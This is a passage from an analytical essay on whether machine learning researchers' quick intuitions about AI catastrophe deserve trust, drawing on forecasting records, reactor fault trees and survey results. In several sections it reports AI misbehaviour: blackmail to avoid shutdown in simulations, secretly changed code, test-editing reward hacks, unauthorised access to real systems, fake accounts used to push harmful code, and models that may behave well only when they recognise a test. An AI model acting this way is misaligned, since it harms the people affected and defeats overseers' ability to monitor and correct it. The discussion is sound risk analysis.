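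Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, explains why such a record can mislead. He imagines a world in which a large catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, and so takes fifty years on average to arrive. Until it happens, forecasters who put the yearly chance at roughly 0 have a better record than those who correctly put it at 2 per cent.

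Suppose we score a yearly forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for a quiet year. Lower scores are better. In each quiet year, a person who says 0 scores 0 and a person who says 2 per cent scores 0.0004. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, their totals are 1.00 and 0.98, so the forecaster who gave the correct probability is behind for forty-nine years and finishes only slightly ahead.

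The same example shows that a few years without a catastrophe should change anyone's estimate very little. Ten such years in a row are certain if the risk is zero, and have an 82 per cent chance if the risk is 2 per cent a year. They are therefore about 1.2 times as probable if the risk is zero (1 divided by 0.82). This likelihood ratio only slightly favours the person who says 0.

With AI, we may not have even this small amount of evidence. In Sempere's example the risk is the same every year, whereas many people who worry about AI think that only systems above a certain level of ability could cause a catastrophe, perhaps those able to outwit the people supervising them. If nobody has built such a system yet, we should expect no catastrophe so far, whether the danger is real or not. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, and another hundred years without a catastrophe wouldn't change it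 if systems stayed below that level.

Sceptics can fairly object that the worry is impossible to refute if its defenders raise the level they consider dangerous each time a new system turns out to be harmless. But if defenders commit to a rough range in advance, the absence of catastrophe does count against them as systems move through that range.

A researcher who sees AI improve without a catastrophe can become less worried overall and slightly more worried about the next release without contradicting herself. Suppose she gives even odds that some level of ability would cause a catastrophe as soon as it was reached, and thinks that if such a level exists, it is equally likely to be any of the next ten steps. After three steps pass without a catastrophe, she should lower her probability that the level exists from 50 per cent to 41. But she should raise her probability that the next step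 will reach it from 5 per cent to nearly 6, because fewer steps are left.

In this example, the number of steps AI has taken matters, not the number of years that have passed. AI systems were mostly weak in the decades after Michie's poll, so the absence of a catastrophe in that time ruled out very little that anyone had been worried about.

### Silent or wicked?

If machine learning researchers never see the outcome, their environment gives them no feedback on their judgments. It would be wicked only if they also learned something false from it.

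Machine learning researchers' work does seem to teach them something relevant, that faults in AI systems eventually show up and get fixed. This lesson is sound if it also holds for far more capable systems, but if a capable enough system can hide a fault or resist repair, the experience of successfully repairing thousands of models has misled them. Their learning environment is then wicked in Hogarth's sense, because they learned the lesson in a different setting from the one where they apply it.

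Whether the environment is wicked depends partly on whether the danger is real, which is the point in dispute. Anyone who dismisses a researcher's optimism as the product of a wicked environment has assumed that more capable systems will behave differently from today's, while anyone who cites decades of successful debugging as evidence of safety has assumed that they won't. The typhoid case is different because someone could have tested whether the doctor was spreading the disease by making him wash his hands.

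It is safest to say that researchers get no feedback about catastrophe itself and may get misleading feedback about some of the judgments that go into predicting it. Either way, a researcher can grow more confident without learning more about the outcome. Each year that she predicts nothing terrible will happen, and nothing does, may feel to her like a small success.

### The fire in the skyscraper

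Kahneman and Klein's firefighters would be in a similar position in a skyscraper whose structural supports had lost some of their heat shielding. A good commander can often tell that a house is about to collapse because he has been in many burning houses. But he learned how long a floor will hold from buildings whose supports were more or less intact. In the skyscraper, he may not be able to see the damage that matters. Everything he can see might match fires in which the building stood, and he might feel as sure as usual.

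The firefighter climbing the stairs can still read smoke and judge when to call for more crews. But his skill doesn't extend to predicting whether this structure will hold, and he may get no sign of that limit.

The researcher's position is worse than the fire commander's in one respect. The commander's building is already burning, and an engineer with the plans could tell him what happens to steel without its shielding. The researcher has to judge a kind of system that may not exist yet, and that may or may not differ in a way that matters from the ones she knows. She has good grounds for her intuitions about training runs, but they don't draw on any cases in which the system was clever enough to work against the person debugging it, and such cases may never arise.

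Klein regards the ability to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar as a mark of real expertise. Good physicians sometimes realise that a patient fits no category they know, and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. On this view, a researcher's skilled response to the extinction question might be to stop and say that she has never dealt with anything like it. Surveys that ask for a percentage have no obvious place to record this, and if she has to give a number, it won't show that she reacted this way.

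### Quick alarm

Everything so far applies equally to people who fear an AI catastrophe. Imagine a second researcher, who works on AI safety. She spends her days putting language models in situations where they could deceive someone and reading their output to see whether they did. When asked about extinction, she types 40 as quickly as our first researcher typed 5.

Her work quickly shows her whether a model misbehaved in a given test, and after a few hundred tests she may be able to guess which ones will make a model misbehave. But she hasn't seen a catastrophe either, or a test failure that grew into one. If she has never worked through the arguments, her 40 is a snap judgment and has no better claim to be skilled intuition than the other researcher's 5.

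Her environment could also be wicked, in the opposite direction. She designs tests to bring out bad behaviour, so she sees far more of it than an ordinary user would, and she is less likely to remember or publish a test in which nothing happens. People who were already worried are presumably more likely to choose this work and then spend time with each other. A year without serious incidents doesn't correct her, because she can put it down to systems not yet being capable enough. She may be right, but this leaves her with many experiences that could strengthen her alarm and few that could weaken it.

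Armstrong and colleagues treat the two sides less evenly. They report that critics have proposed many ideas that would "easily" remove the danger, some of them in question sessions at conferences, and that the people being criticised found a flaw every time. They infer that the next quick counterargument is probably wrong too, and that it needs public scrutiny before anyone relies on it. This is a reasonable warning about snap dismissals, but the people being criticised identified the supposed flaws themselves, and two of the three authors worked at institutes known for taking the danger seriously. A fair test would also count how often quick arguments for alarm fail. Armstrong and colleagues consider it solid that an AI could behave dangerously, but concede that the claim that it probably would needs extra assumptions.

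The two researchers equally lack practice at judging catastrophe as a whole, but each may be better than the other at judging some parts of it. The safety researcher has probably seen more models behave in ways their developers didn't intend, and more attempts to correct them. If the first researcher has spent ten years watching image models improve, she may be better at guessing what the next generation will be able to do. Neither has had enough practice at judging irreversible harm or how governments would respond for a quick answer to be worth more than anyone else's.

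## Could researchers judge catastrophe soundly without having seen one?

The engineer who could tell the fire commander about unshielded steel could judge the danger soundly even if she had never seen a skyscraper burn, because laboratories have heated steel beams until they sagged, and the plans show how much weight each column carries. Engineers can also reject a bridge design without first building the bridge and seeing it fail. If nobody could judge a disaster without having seen one like it, we would have to reject a lot of engineering, as well as both the warnings and the reassurances about AI.

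Kahneman and Klein's test doesn't conflict with this, because their conditions are for trusting a judgment that comes without reasons. The engineer has reasons. She needs experience to do the calculation well, but a colleague who doubts her can check it for mistakes and doesn't have to trust her feeling about the building.

A machine learning researcher might also have good grounds for a judgment about catastrophe. She might reason from how AI systems work, extrapolate from a familiar fault, or learn from the less serious ways current systems misbehave. Any of these could support a considered judgment, but it is less clear that they could support an answer of 5 from someone who has never studied the arguments.

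### Arguments a reader can check

A causal model predicts what will happen from facts about a situation, so different facts would give a different prediction. Physicists use such models constantly. Armstrong and colleagues call them a luxury in most other fields, where experts understand the causes less well and have to fill the gaps with judgment.

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive depend heavily on judgment. Even someone who extends a trend in computing power has to decide how much power human-level AI would need. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that these forecasts generally contain "little useful information". They rate some claims about how AI systems would behave more highly, because readers can check the arguments for those claims without trusting the person who made them.

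Their main example is a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, who imagined a superintelligent chess computer whose only goal is to play well. Like the machine in Russell's argument, it would have reason to acquire resources and keep itself running. It would also have reason to stop anyone from changing its goal. Each of these "drives" would help it play chess, even though nobody programmed them into it.

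Armstrong and colleagues accept that an AI could develop such drives, as they do for dangerous behaviour in general, but find that the claim that it probably would depends on assumptions Omohundro left unstated. He relied on a theorem that other agents can exploit anyone whose choices are inconsistent in certain ways, which would give an AI a reason to become strictly consistent. But people are inconsistent too, and they mostly lose small amounts, on things like extended warranties. Many people also turn down powerful careers, so intelligence doesn't always lead to a desire for power. His argument also depends on the AI having fairly simple goals and being willing to sacrifice anything else to them.

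These assumptions may be true. A reader who doubts one can say which, which narrows the disagreement from whether AI will kill everyone to whether that assumption holds. Armstrong and colleagues suggest treating Omohundro's machine like the simplified buyers and sellers in an economist's model of supply and demand. A designer who thinks her system would be safer can explain how it differs from that machine.

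Our researcher's training would help her with some of this, since she probably knows more than Omohundro's average reader about whether neural networks end up with simple goals. But she can't apply that knowledge to an argument she doesn't know, and she had never looked at this one when she typed her 5. Even if she had, the argument supports the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe much better than it supports any particular percentage. To get a percentage from a causal model, she would need to know how often each part of it goes wrong.

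### A meltdown nobody had seen

Nuclear engineers have done this for reactors. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited MIT professor Norman Rasmussen to estimate the chance of a major accident at a nuclear power plant (*Nuclear News*, 2021). His team of about 60 people took three years to produce the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400. American commercial reactors of the relevant type had by then run for a combined total of about 200 years without melting any fuel, so the team wrote that the risks had to be "estimated, rather than measured".

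The team used fault trees, diagrams that start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. The core melts only if the emergency cooling also fails, which happens if a valve sticks or if two pumps both fail to start. The valve sticks once in 1,000 attempts, and each pump fails once in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, so the emergency cooling fails about 11 times in 10,000. Multiplying this by the yearly chance of a broken pipe gives roughly one melted core in 900,000 years.

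These numbers are invented, and a real reactor has thousands of safety components. But engineers can test valves to learn how often they stick, without needing a meltdown.

They can still get the tree wrong. If both pumps depend on a power supply that fails once in 100 attempts, the answer becomes one melted core in about 90,000 years. An engineer who overlooked the power supply would be wrong by a factor of ten, even if she had measured every pump and valve perfectly.

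WASH-1400 estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The team put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at roughly a factor of five in either direction. If that applied to core melts, the range would be from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000 reactor-years.

The later record looks worse than WASH-1400's central estimate. After the Fukushima disaster, Rose and Sweeting (2016) analysed past core-melt accidents and estimated a rate of one per 3,704 reactor-years, more than five times the WASH-1400 figure. They had to work from lists compiled by a newspaper and an energy researcher because the International Atomic Energy Agency had no public list. In *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, Visualizing Energy counts ten events that damaged a reactor core in more than 19,000 reactor-years, or about one in 1,900, but argues that the real risk is significantly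 lower.

Neither figure is a clean test of WASH-1400, because the worldwide record includes designs such as Chernobyl's, and the study covered only water-cooled reactors of the kind then in use in the United States. The first American test came in 1979, after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation, when part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. At one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing one by then was about 2 per cent. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* nevertheless judged the accident consistent with the probability Rasmussen's team had given for a release of that kind, but one accident can't settle whether the team's estimates were right.

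An estimate within a factor of five or ten is respectable for an accident that hadn't yet happened to this type of reactor. It also shows that even a careful analysis can leave a lot of uncertainty. If our researcher's estimate of 5 per cent were too low by a factor of ten, the right answer would be 50 per cent.

Rasmussen's team was better at identifying what might go wrong than at estimating how likely it was. Thomas Wellock explains in a short history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also called *The Reactor Safety Study*, that officials had wanted to show the public that reactors were safe. WASH-1400's summary presented very low probabilities more confidently than the limited data justified. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the NRC disavowed the summary. The Three Mile Island accident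 two months later involved both a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes, which WASH-1400 had identified as important routes to a meltdown.

### What an AI fault tree would lack

Someone drawing the same kind of tree for AI would have few measured failure rates to use. Engineers can test a thousand valves of the same design, but nobody can train a thousand systems more capable than any that exist and count how many end up with dangerous goals. Researchers also lack an agreed theory of how training produces goals, whereas Rasmussen's team knew roughly at what temperature the fuel would melt and why it stayed hot after shutdown.

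Judging whether safeguards would fail independently is harder still. Two pumps can fail together because they share a power supply, but an AI might also look for weaknesses in the backup system. An AI that can deceive one monitor might deceive the others for the same reason, and multiplying their separate failure rates would then greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail. Analysts can't correct for this as engineers do for a shared power supply, because how often it would happen is disputed.

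A close equivalent is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the maker of the Claude models assesses the danger from its own systems. In the part on misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims its developers didn't intend, Anthropic divides its case into numbered claims. For instance, it considers its models "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and it considers severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that something would prevent catastrophic harm.

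This resembles a fault tree with words where the reactor study had failure rates. The structure is still useful because an outsider can dispute one claim without arguing about the whole conclusion. But the words depend on the judgment of people who had studied the question at length, and a researcher who has never seen the tree can't base her quick answer on their reasons.

### Extending a familiar fault

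A quick answer might have better support if it draws on experience with badly specified objectives, which machine learning researchers encounter repeatedly. For example, when a programmer asks an AI agent to make software pass its tests, the agent may edit the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the objective failed to rule out. Someone who has seen it often enough can look at a proposed objective and guess at once how a system will exploit it. She will usually find out soon whether she was right, so her guess could well be skilled intuition.

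She might then reason that a much more capable system would also exploit flaws in its objective, with worse results. This argument is sensible, but it assumes that the familiar pattern will continue, and that people won't catch the more capable system's cheating or learn to specify objectives better. Harrington, the Navy pilot, had an excellent rule for lining up his plane, but it failed in a new plane because the seats were in a different place. A researcher extending a rule about reward hacking has to work out which differences between today's systems and later ones would make the rule fail.

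Recent experience shows how hard it is to judge these risks intuitively. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), written for colleagues at Anthropic, reviews some of the difficulties that researchers had anticipated. One was that a model trained only to predict text might become an agent with its own goals. Hubinger and his collaborators had argued that this shouldn't happen, and so far it mostly hasn't, even in much larger models. But he reports that models that learned to cheat on realistic training tasks, which is known as reward hacking, have gone on to misbehave egregiously in other ways.

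A researcher who had spent years fixing reward hacks one at a time could easily have missed that the fault might spread. One who expected every predicted danger to materialise would have been wrong about text prediction. Hubinger thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones, so even knowing well how these systems behave now doesn't by itself show how they will behave later.

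This experience bears mainly on one of the five judgments behind our researcher's estimate, whether training will produce unintended goals, so her quick opinion on that question might deserve some attention.

### Learning from misbehaviour

Unlike the scientists in Michie's poll, researchers in 2026 have a growing collection of cases in which capable AI systems have done things their developers plainly didn't want. Some of these cases come from simulations. In 2025, researchers reported that models from several companies would blackmail a user in experimental scenarios to avoid being shut down. A year later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described further simulated cases in which AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next.

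Others involved real victims. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

Kahneman and Klein's second condition requires rapid and unequivocal feedback, and the feedback from these incidents was neither. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident, which happened in January, only in August, while gathering material for an outside evaluator. A much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. This is reassuring about how often such incidents happen, but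 someone who formed an intuition about these models in the spring would have done so without knowing about the January incident.

People also disagreed about what the incidents meant. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin. According to Calvin, the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. The configuration error explains how the models could reach real systems, but it doesn't show whether a better-behaved model would have noticed that the systems were real and stopped.

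A similar dispute followed a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better or may have been better at recognising a test.

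If better training explains the improvement, a researcher should become less worried. If the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test, their behaviour reveals little about what they would do elsewhere, and she should perhaps become more worried, since they have become harder to test. The transcripts could look the same in either case. AISI's testing suggests that this problem is growing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening.

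### Low risk, for the moment

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to make the models behave, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

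The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

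Both reviews are good news about the models they cover. But the October review's reasoning suggests that experience with such models does little to train anyone's intuition about catastrophe. The models may be harmless only because they aren't yet capable enough to cause one, which is also why researchers learn little from quiet years.

Doubts about the methods weaken the lesson further. Suppose a company's checks always indicate low risk when the risk is low, but also do so 70% of the time when it is higher. A reassuring report is then only about 1.4 times as likely when the risk is low as when it is higher (1 divided by 0.7). METR gave no such figures, and the true ones could be better or worse. But a researcher who sees several reassuring reports may become more confident than the reports justify, particularly if the checks behind them all miss the same problems.

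### Who could learn from this?

How much misbehaviour people see depends heavily on how they use AI. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher who runs AI agents on long, difficult tasks says his way of working probably makes their faults both more common and more visible. He often gives them work that is hard to check and lets them run unsupervised. Someone who asks a chatbot for short pieces of code and tests each one would see a much better-behaved system. The researcher's verdict is nearly the opposite of Hubinger's "pretty well aligned", although the two may have had different models in mind or meant different things by "aligned".

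Most machine learning researchers have less direct access to the evidence than either man does. Our researcher, who trains image models, would probably learn about the security incidents from a news story months later, with the cause still in dispute. She could read Anthropic's account and METR's reviews and change her mind, but that would be a considered judgment.

The best candidates for skilled intuition are evaluators who read transcripts every day and later find out what the model did and, where possible, why. An evaluator might come to sense that a model is about to misbehave before she can say which line suggests it, much as the neonatal nurses sensed infections. Her colleagues could test this by showing her the first half of each transcript, asking her to predict the second, and comparing her predictions with those of someone new to the job. If she did well, they would have reason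 to trust her quick judgments about similar models in similar tests, but not yet about extinction.

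## How good have researchers' judgments been where the outcome is known?

People have also tested machine learning researchers' predictions by comparing them with later results. None of these predictions was about catastrophe, but they help show the limits of the researchers' skill. Some results arrived within weeks, while others took years. If Kahneman and Klein are right that intuition depends on quick, clear feedback, researchers should do best on the questions they can check soonest.

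### Which idea will work?

Machine learning researchers have to choose which ideas to test, because testing is slow and expensive. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they choose. The team collected pairs of competing ideas from recent conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its own safety rules, and removed the results. They then gave 25 researchers who work on language pairs from a topic each knew, and asked which idea had won on more of the tests in the original paper. About two-thirds of the researchers had published on their topic. The 25 researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each judgment, far longer than our researcher spent on extinction.

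Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs of ideas, and the majority picked the better idea 22 times, or 48.9%, which is about what chance would produce. The sample is small, so the researchers may have a little more skill than this suggests. A panel that was right 60% of the time in the long run would get 22 or fewer pairs right about one time in twelve.

Wen and colleagues also took the best researcher on each topic, and these five people together scored 60%. This isn't good evidence that some researchers judge ideas better than others, because Wen and colleagues chose them after seeing the scores. If five people flipped coins for nine pairs each, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average.

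Mathematics seems to have been one thing that misled the researchers. When the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one, they often preferred it anyway. They may have been judging how sophisticated each idea seemed, much as the baseball scouts judged players by their looks.

The outcomes were partly predictable. Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and their results, and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The model got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Leading models without this training did no better than chance. Wen and colleagues can't rule out that their system relies on accidental features of the descriptions, but the descriptions probably contain some real cues to which idea will work.

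If so, the researchers mainly lacked practice. In an earlier study that Wen and colleagues drew on, experts took an average of 103 hours to carry out one idea. At that rate, someone who did nothing else would see about 20 results a year and would need three centuries to see as many as the model was given. Our researcher gets far more practice than that with learning rates.

Researchers can also agree with each other without being right. In the same experiment, each person's choice matched the majority's 75% of the time, but the majority was wrong about half the time. The 75% is also not much above chance. Each person's vote counts towards the majority, so even five random votes would match their own majority 69% of the time on average.

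In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs of proposals that experts had labelled. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, and Baig and colleagues estimate that a human would match them 77% of the time. The 77% measures how much people agree about what good safety research looks like, not whether the proposals they prefer would make AI safer.

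### Programmers who felt faster

Machine learning experts have also tried to predict how useful their own field's products are. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the programmer could use AI tools.

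Becker and colleagues asked 54 machine learning experts from leading companies and universities to forecast how AI would change the time programmers took to complete tasks in their study. The experts received detailed information about the study, and most could earn up to $50 for an accurate answer. On average, they predicted that AI would cut the time by 38%, and 34 economists predicted 39%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI.

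The programmers themselves had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing their tasks they still believed it had saved them 20%. They had spent many hours with the tools, but a programmer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it. Like the personnel manager, she sees only one side of the comparison, and she can easily judge the time saved by how the work felt.

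The same programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each had contributed to the project for years and had seen how long such jobs took. They were therefore skilled at one part of the forecast but got even the direction of the other part wrong, which is an example of fractionated expertise.

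Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from their result. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers knew them so well that an AI tool had little to add. The tools have also improved. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI available in late 2025 cut task times by 18% for programmers who had returned from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes a 9% slowdown. METR also thinks the true savings could be much larger, because the programmers and tasks that would have shown larger savings tended to drop out of the experiment.

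In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had added to the value of their work. METR suspects this is because its staff remembered the gap between how fast the programmers in the trial felt they worked and how fast they did work.

Becker and colleagues asked about the AI tools of early 2025, and the experts expected too much of them. The experts' figure of 38% may still prove accurate for later tools, or even too low. Many of the better-known errors, by contrast, were underestimates of AI.

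### Sixty years of dates

Forecasts of human-level AI get much slower feedback. Armstrong and colleagues' database contains 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which give a date for the arrival of human-level AI. The standard deviation of these dates, a measure of their spread, was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

A spread of 26 years limits how many of the experts can be right, though it doesn't directly measure accuracy, since one of two equally scattered groups can be closer to the truth on average. If the experts' dates followed a bell curve, no more than about 15% could fall within five years of the true date, whatever that is. An outsider who picked one of these experts at random would learn very little about when to expect human-level AI.

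### The same questions in 2016 and 2022

Researchers' forecasts of smaller milestones can be checked sooner. In 2016 Grace and her collaborators asked 352 AI researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or winning at poker. They counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts about six and a half years later. The researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that ten were. He also scored each forecast by its squared error, as in the example of the quiet years. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, and the researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long or come one and a half times as fast.

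This is a respectable result, but giving every task the same 28% chance would have done nearly as well, scoring about 0.22 and also predicting nine successes. The researchers were roughly right about how many tasks AI would master, but their judgments about which ones improved their score only slightly. Levermore's method counts slightly against them because he rounded most of their probabilities down.

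Levermore is more impressed by how the researchers ordered the tasks. When he randomly shuffled their predicted dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. But shuffling often matched a confident forecast with the wrong task, which scores worse than a noncommittal forecast, so the shuffled forecasts are easy to outperform.

The researchers did much worse when Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents who were nearly all new. Alexander compares the two sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table gives some of his examples, with the years in which the typical respondent thought AI would have an even chance of managing each task.

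| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | When AI first did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
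| Provide telephone banking as well as a person | 2022 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 |

By Alexander's count, the 2016 respondents forecast six tasks too early and six too late. The 2022 respondents forecast nine tasks too late and none too early. For eight of those nine, they had given less than a 10% chance that AI would do the task so soon.

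Some of these errors were about milestones AI had already reached. It beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents predicted this would not happen until 2027. Alexander considers whether they misread the question because they didn't expect a survey to ask about something that had already happened. But they also expected five other milestones to take between four and ten years, and the judges he relies on credited ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed, with all five.

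Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that seemed to fit how hard a task sounded, rather than forecasting a date. They may have put an easy-sounding task about three years away, a middling one five to ten, and a very hard one about fifty. Forecasts made this way should move six years later when six years pass, while forecasts of a particular date shouldn't move without new information. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical forecast moved three years later, halfway between those predictions.

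This explanation also makes the good result from 2016 less impressive. A habit of saying "seven years" about high-school essays, without knowing when AI would manage them, gave the right answer in 2016 because AI happened to do so in 2023. The same habit gave a wrong answer the next time Grace and colleagues asked. The habit looks very much like attribute substitution, although nobody recorded what the respondents were thinking.

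Researchers also predicted some advances too early. In 2016 the typical respondent was 90% sure that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players within six years, and it didn't. In 2022 respondents again expected AI to master Angry Birds before any other task, but it still hadn't by mid-2023. Telephone banking and laundry also took longer than the 2016 group expected. Levermore concludes that AI had advanced faster than researchers expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Because the errors went in both directions, moving every forecast earlier or later by the same few years wouldn't have corrected them.

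### Mathematics came early

The 2023 survey is more recent and much larger, but AI has already progressed faster than some of its answers predicted. On average, Grace and colleagues' respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. They thought AI would be able to prove publishable theorems in 22 years, and expected it to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it managed either.

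Three years later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he found it while working with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and a group of independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

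On a strict reading, the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't meet the milestone, because Grace and colleagues asked when AI could solve such a problem "without more input from humans". By Alpöge's own account, reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search, beginning in an easier mathematical setting and moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that he considers essential. A headline like Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), which suggests that AI has met the milestone, leaves out his role.

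The milestone for theorems is stricter in another way, because it requires AI to come up with publishable theorems and prove them "routinely and autonomously". A couple of spectacular solutions to problems that people posed long ago don't show that AI can do this.

Even so, the forecasts look far too late. The respondents' date for a Millennium-type problem works out to 2050, which could still be right only if solving one without someone in Alpöge's role takes another 24 years. Respondents were also estimating when the milestone would be feasible, so it would count as met a year before any laboratory managed it.

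The expected order was wrong too. Whether AI can write a novel good enough for the bestseller list is debatable. But even if it could on the day of the survey, it was helping to solve the hardest problems in mathematics three years later, whereas the researchers had expected a gap of twenty years.

In the respondents' defence, an even chance by 2050 is compatible with some chance by 2026, and events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Armstrong and Sotala also used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem where nobody could predict when it would be solved. In their view, the mistake was to hold any firm opinion about the timing.

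The respondents may have done no better with their own profession. They expected AI to need 19 years before it could take a one-sentence research question, run a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. By mid-2025, Wen and colleagues could cite a fully AI-written paper that had passed peer review at a workshop attached to one of those conferences. A workshop has lower standards than the main conference, and people had chosen the three most promising papers from a much larger pool to submit. Even so, the remaining progress seemed likely to take less than the 17 years left in the forecast.

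Forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive can't be scored yet. The surveys define HLMI as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 the combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2060. A year later, that date was 2047. At least one of these dates must be wrong by more than six years. The change also suggests that one eventful year, which included the release of ChatGPT, affected respondents more than the previous six years, when the date moved by only one year.

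### Experts against practised forecasters

Researchers may know AI well enough but lack skill at forecasting in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows a comparison between specialists and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting all sorts of events, because its 169 participants included both. By 2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists those answers and the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

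| What happened | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the specialists gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Knowing the field evidently helped. But the four results came from the same burst of progress, so they are not independent tests, and a specialist who was merely enthusiastic about AI would have scored just as well.

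Across all the resolved questions, which also covered energy and weapons, specialists answering within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed nothing would change. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

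Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though it still didn't clearly beat the trend. This is somewhat reassuring for people who rely on surveys, since combining forecasts cancels out errors made in different directions, but it can't remove an error that most respondents share. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and their typical forecast for poker was still eight years too late.

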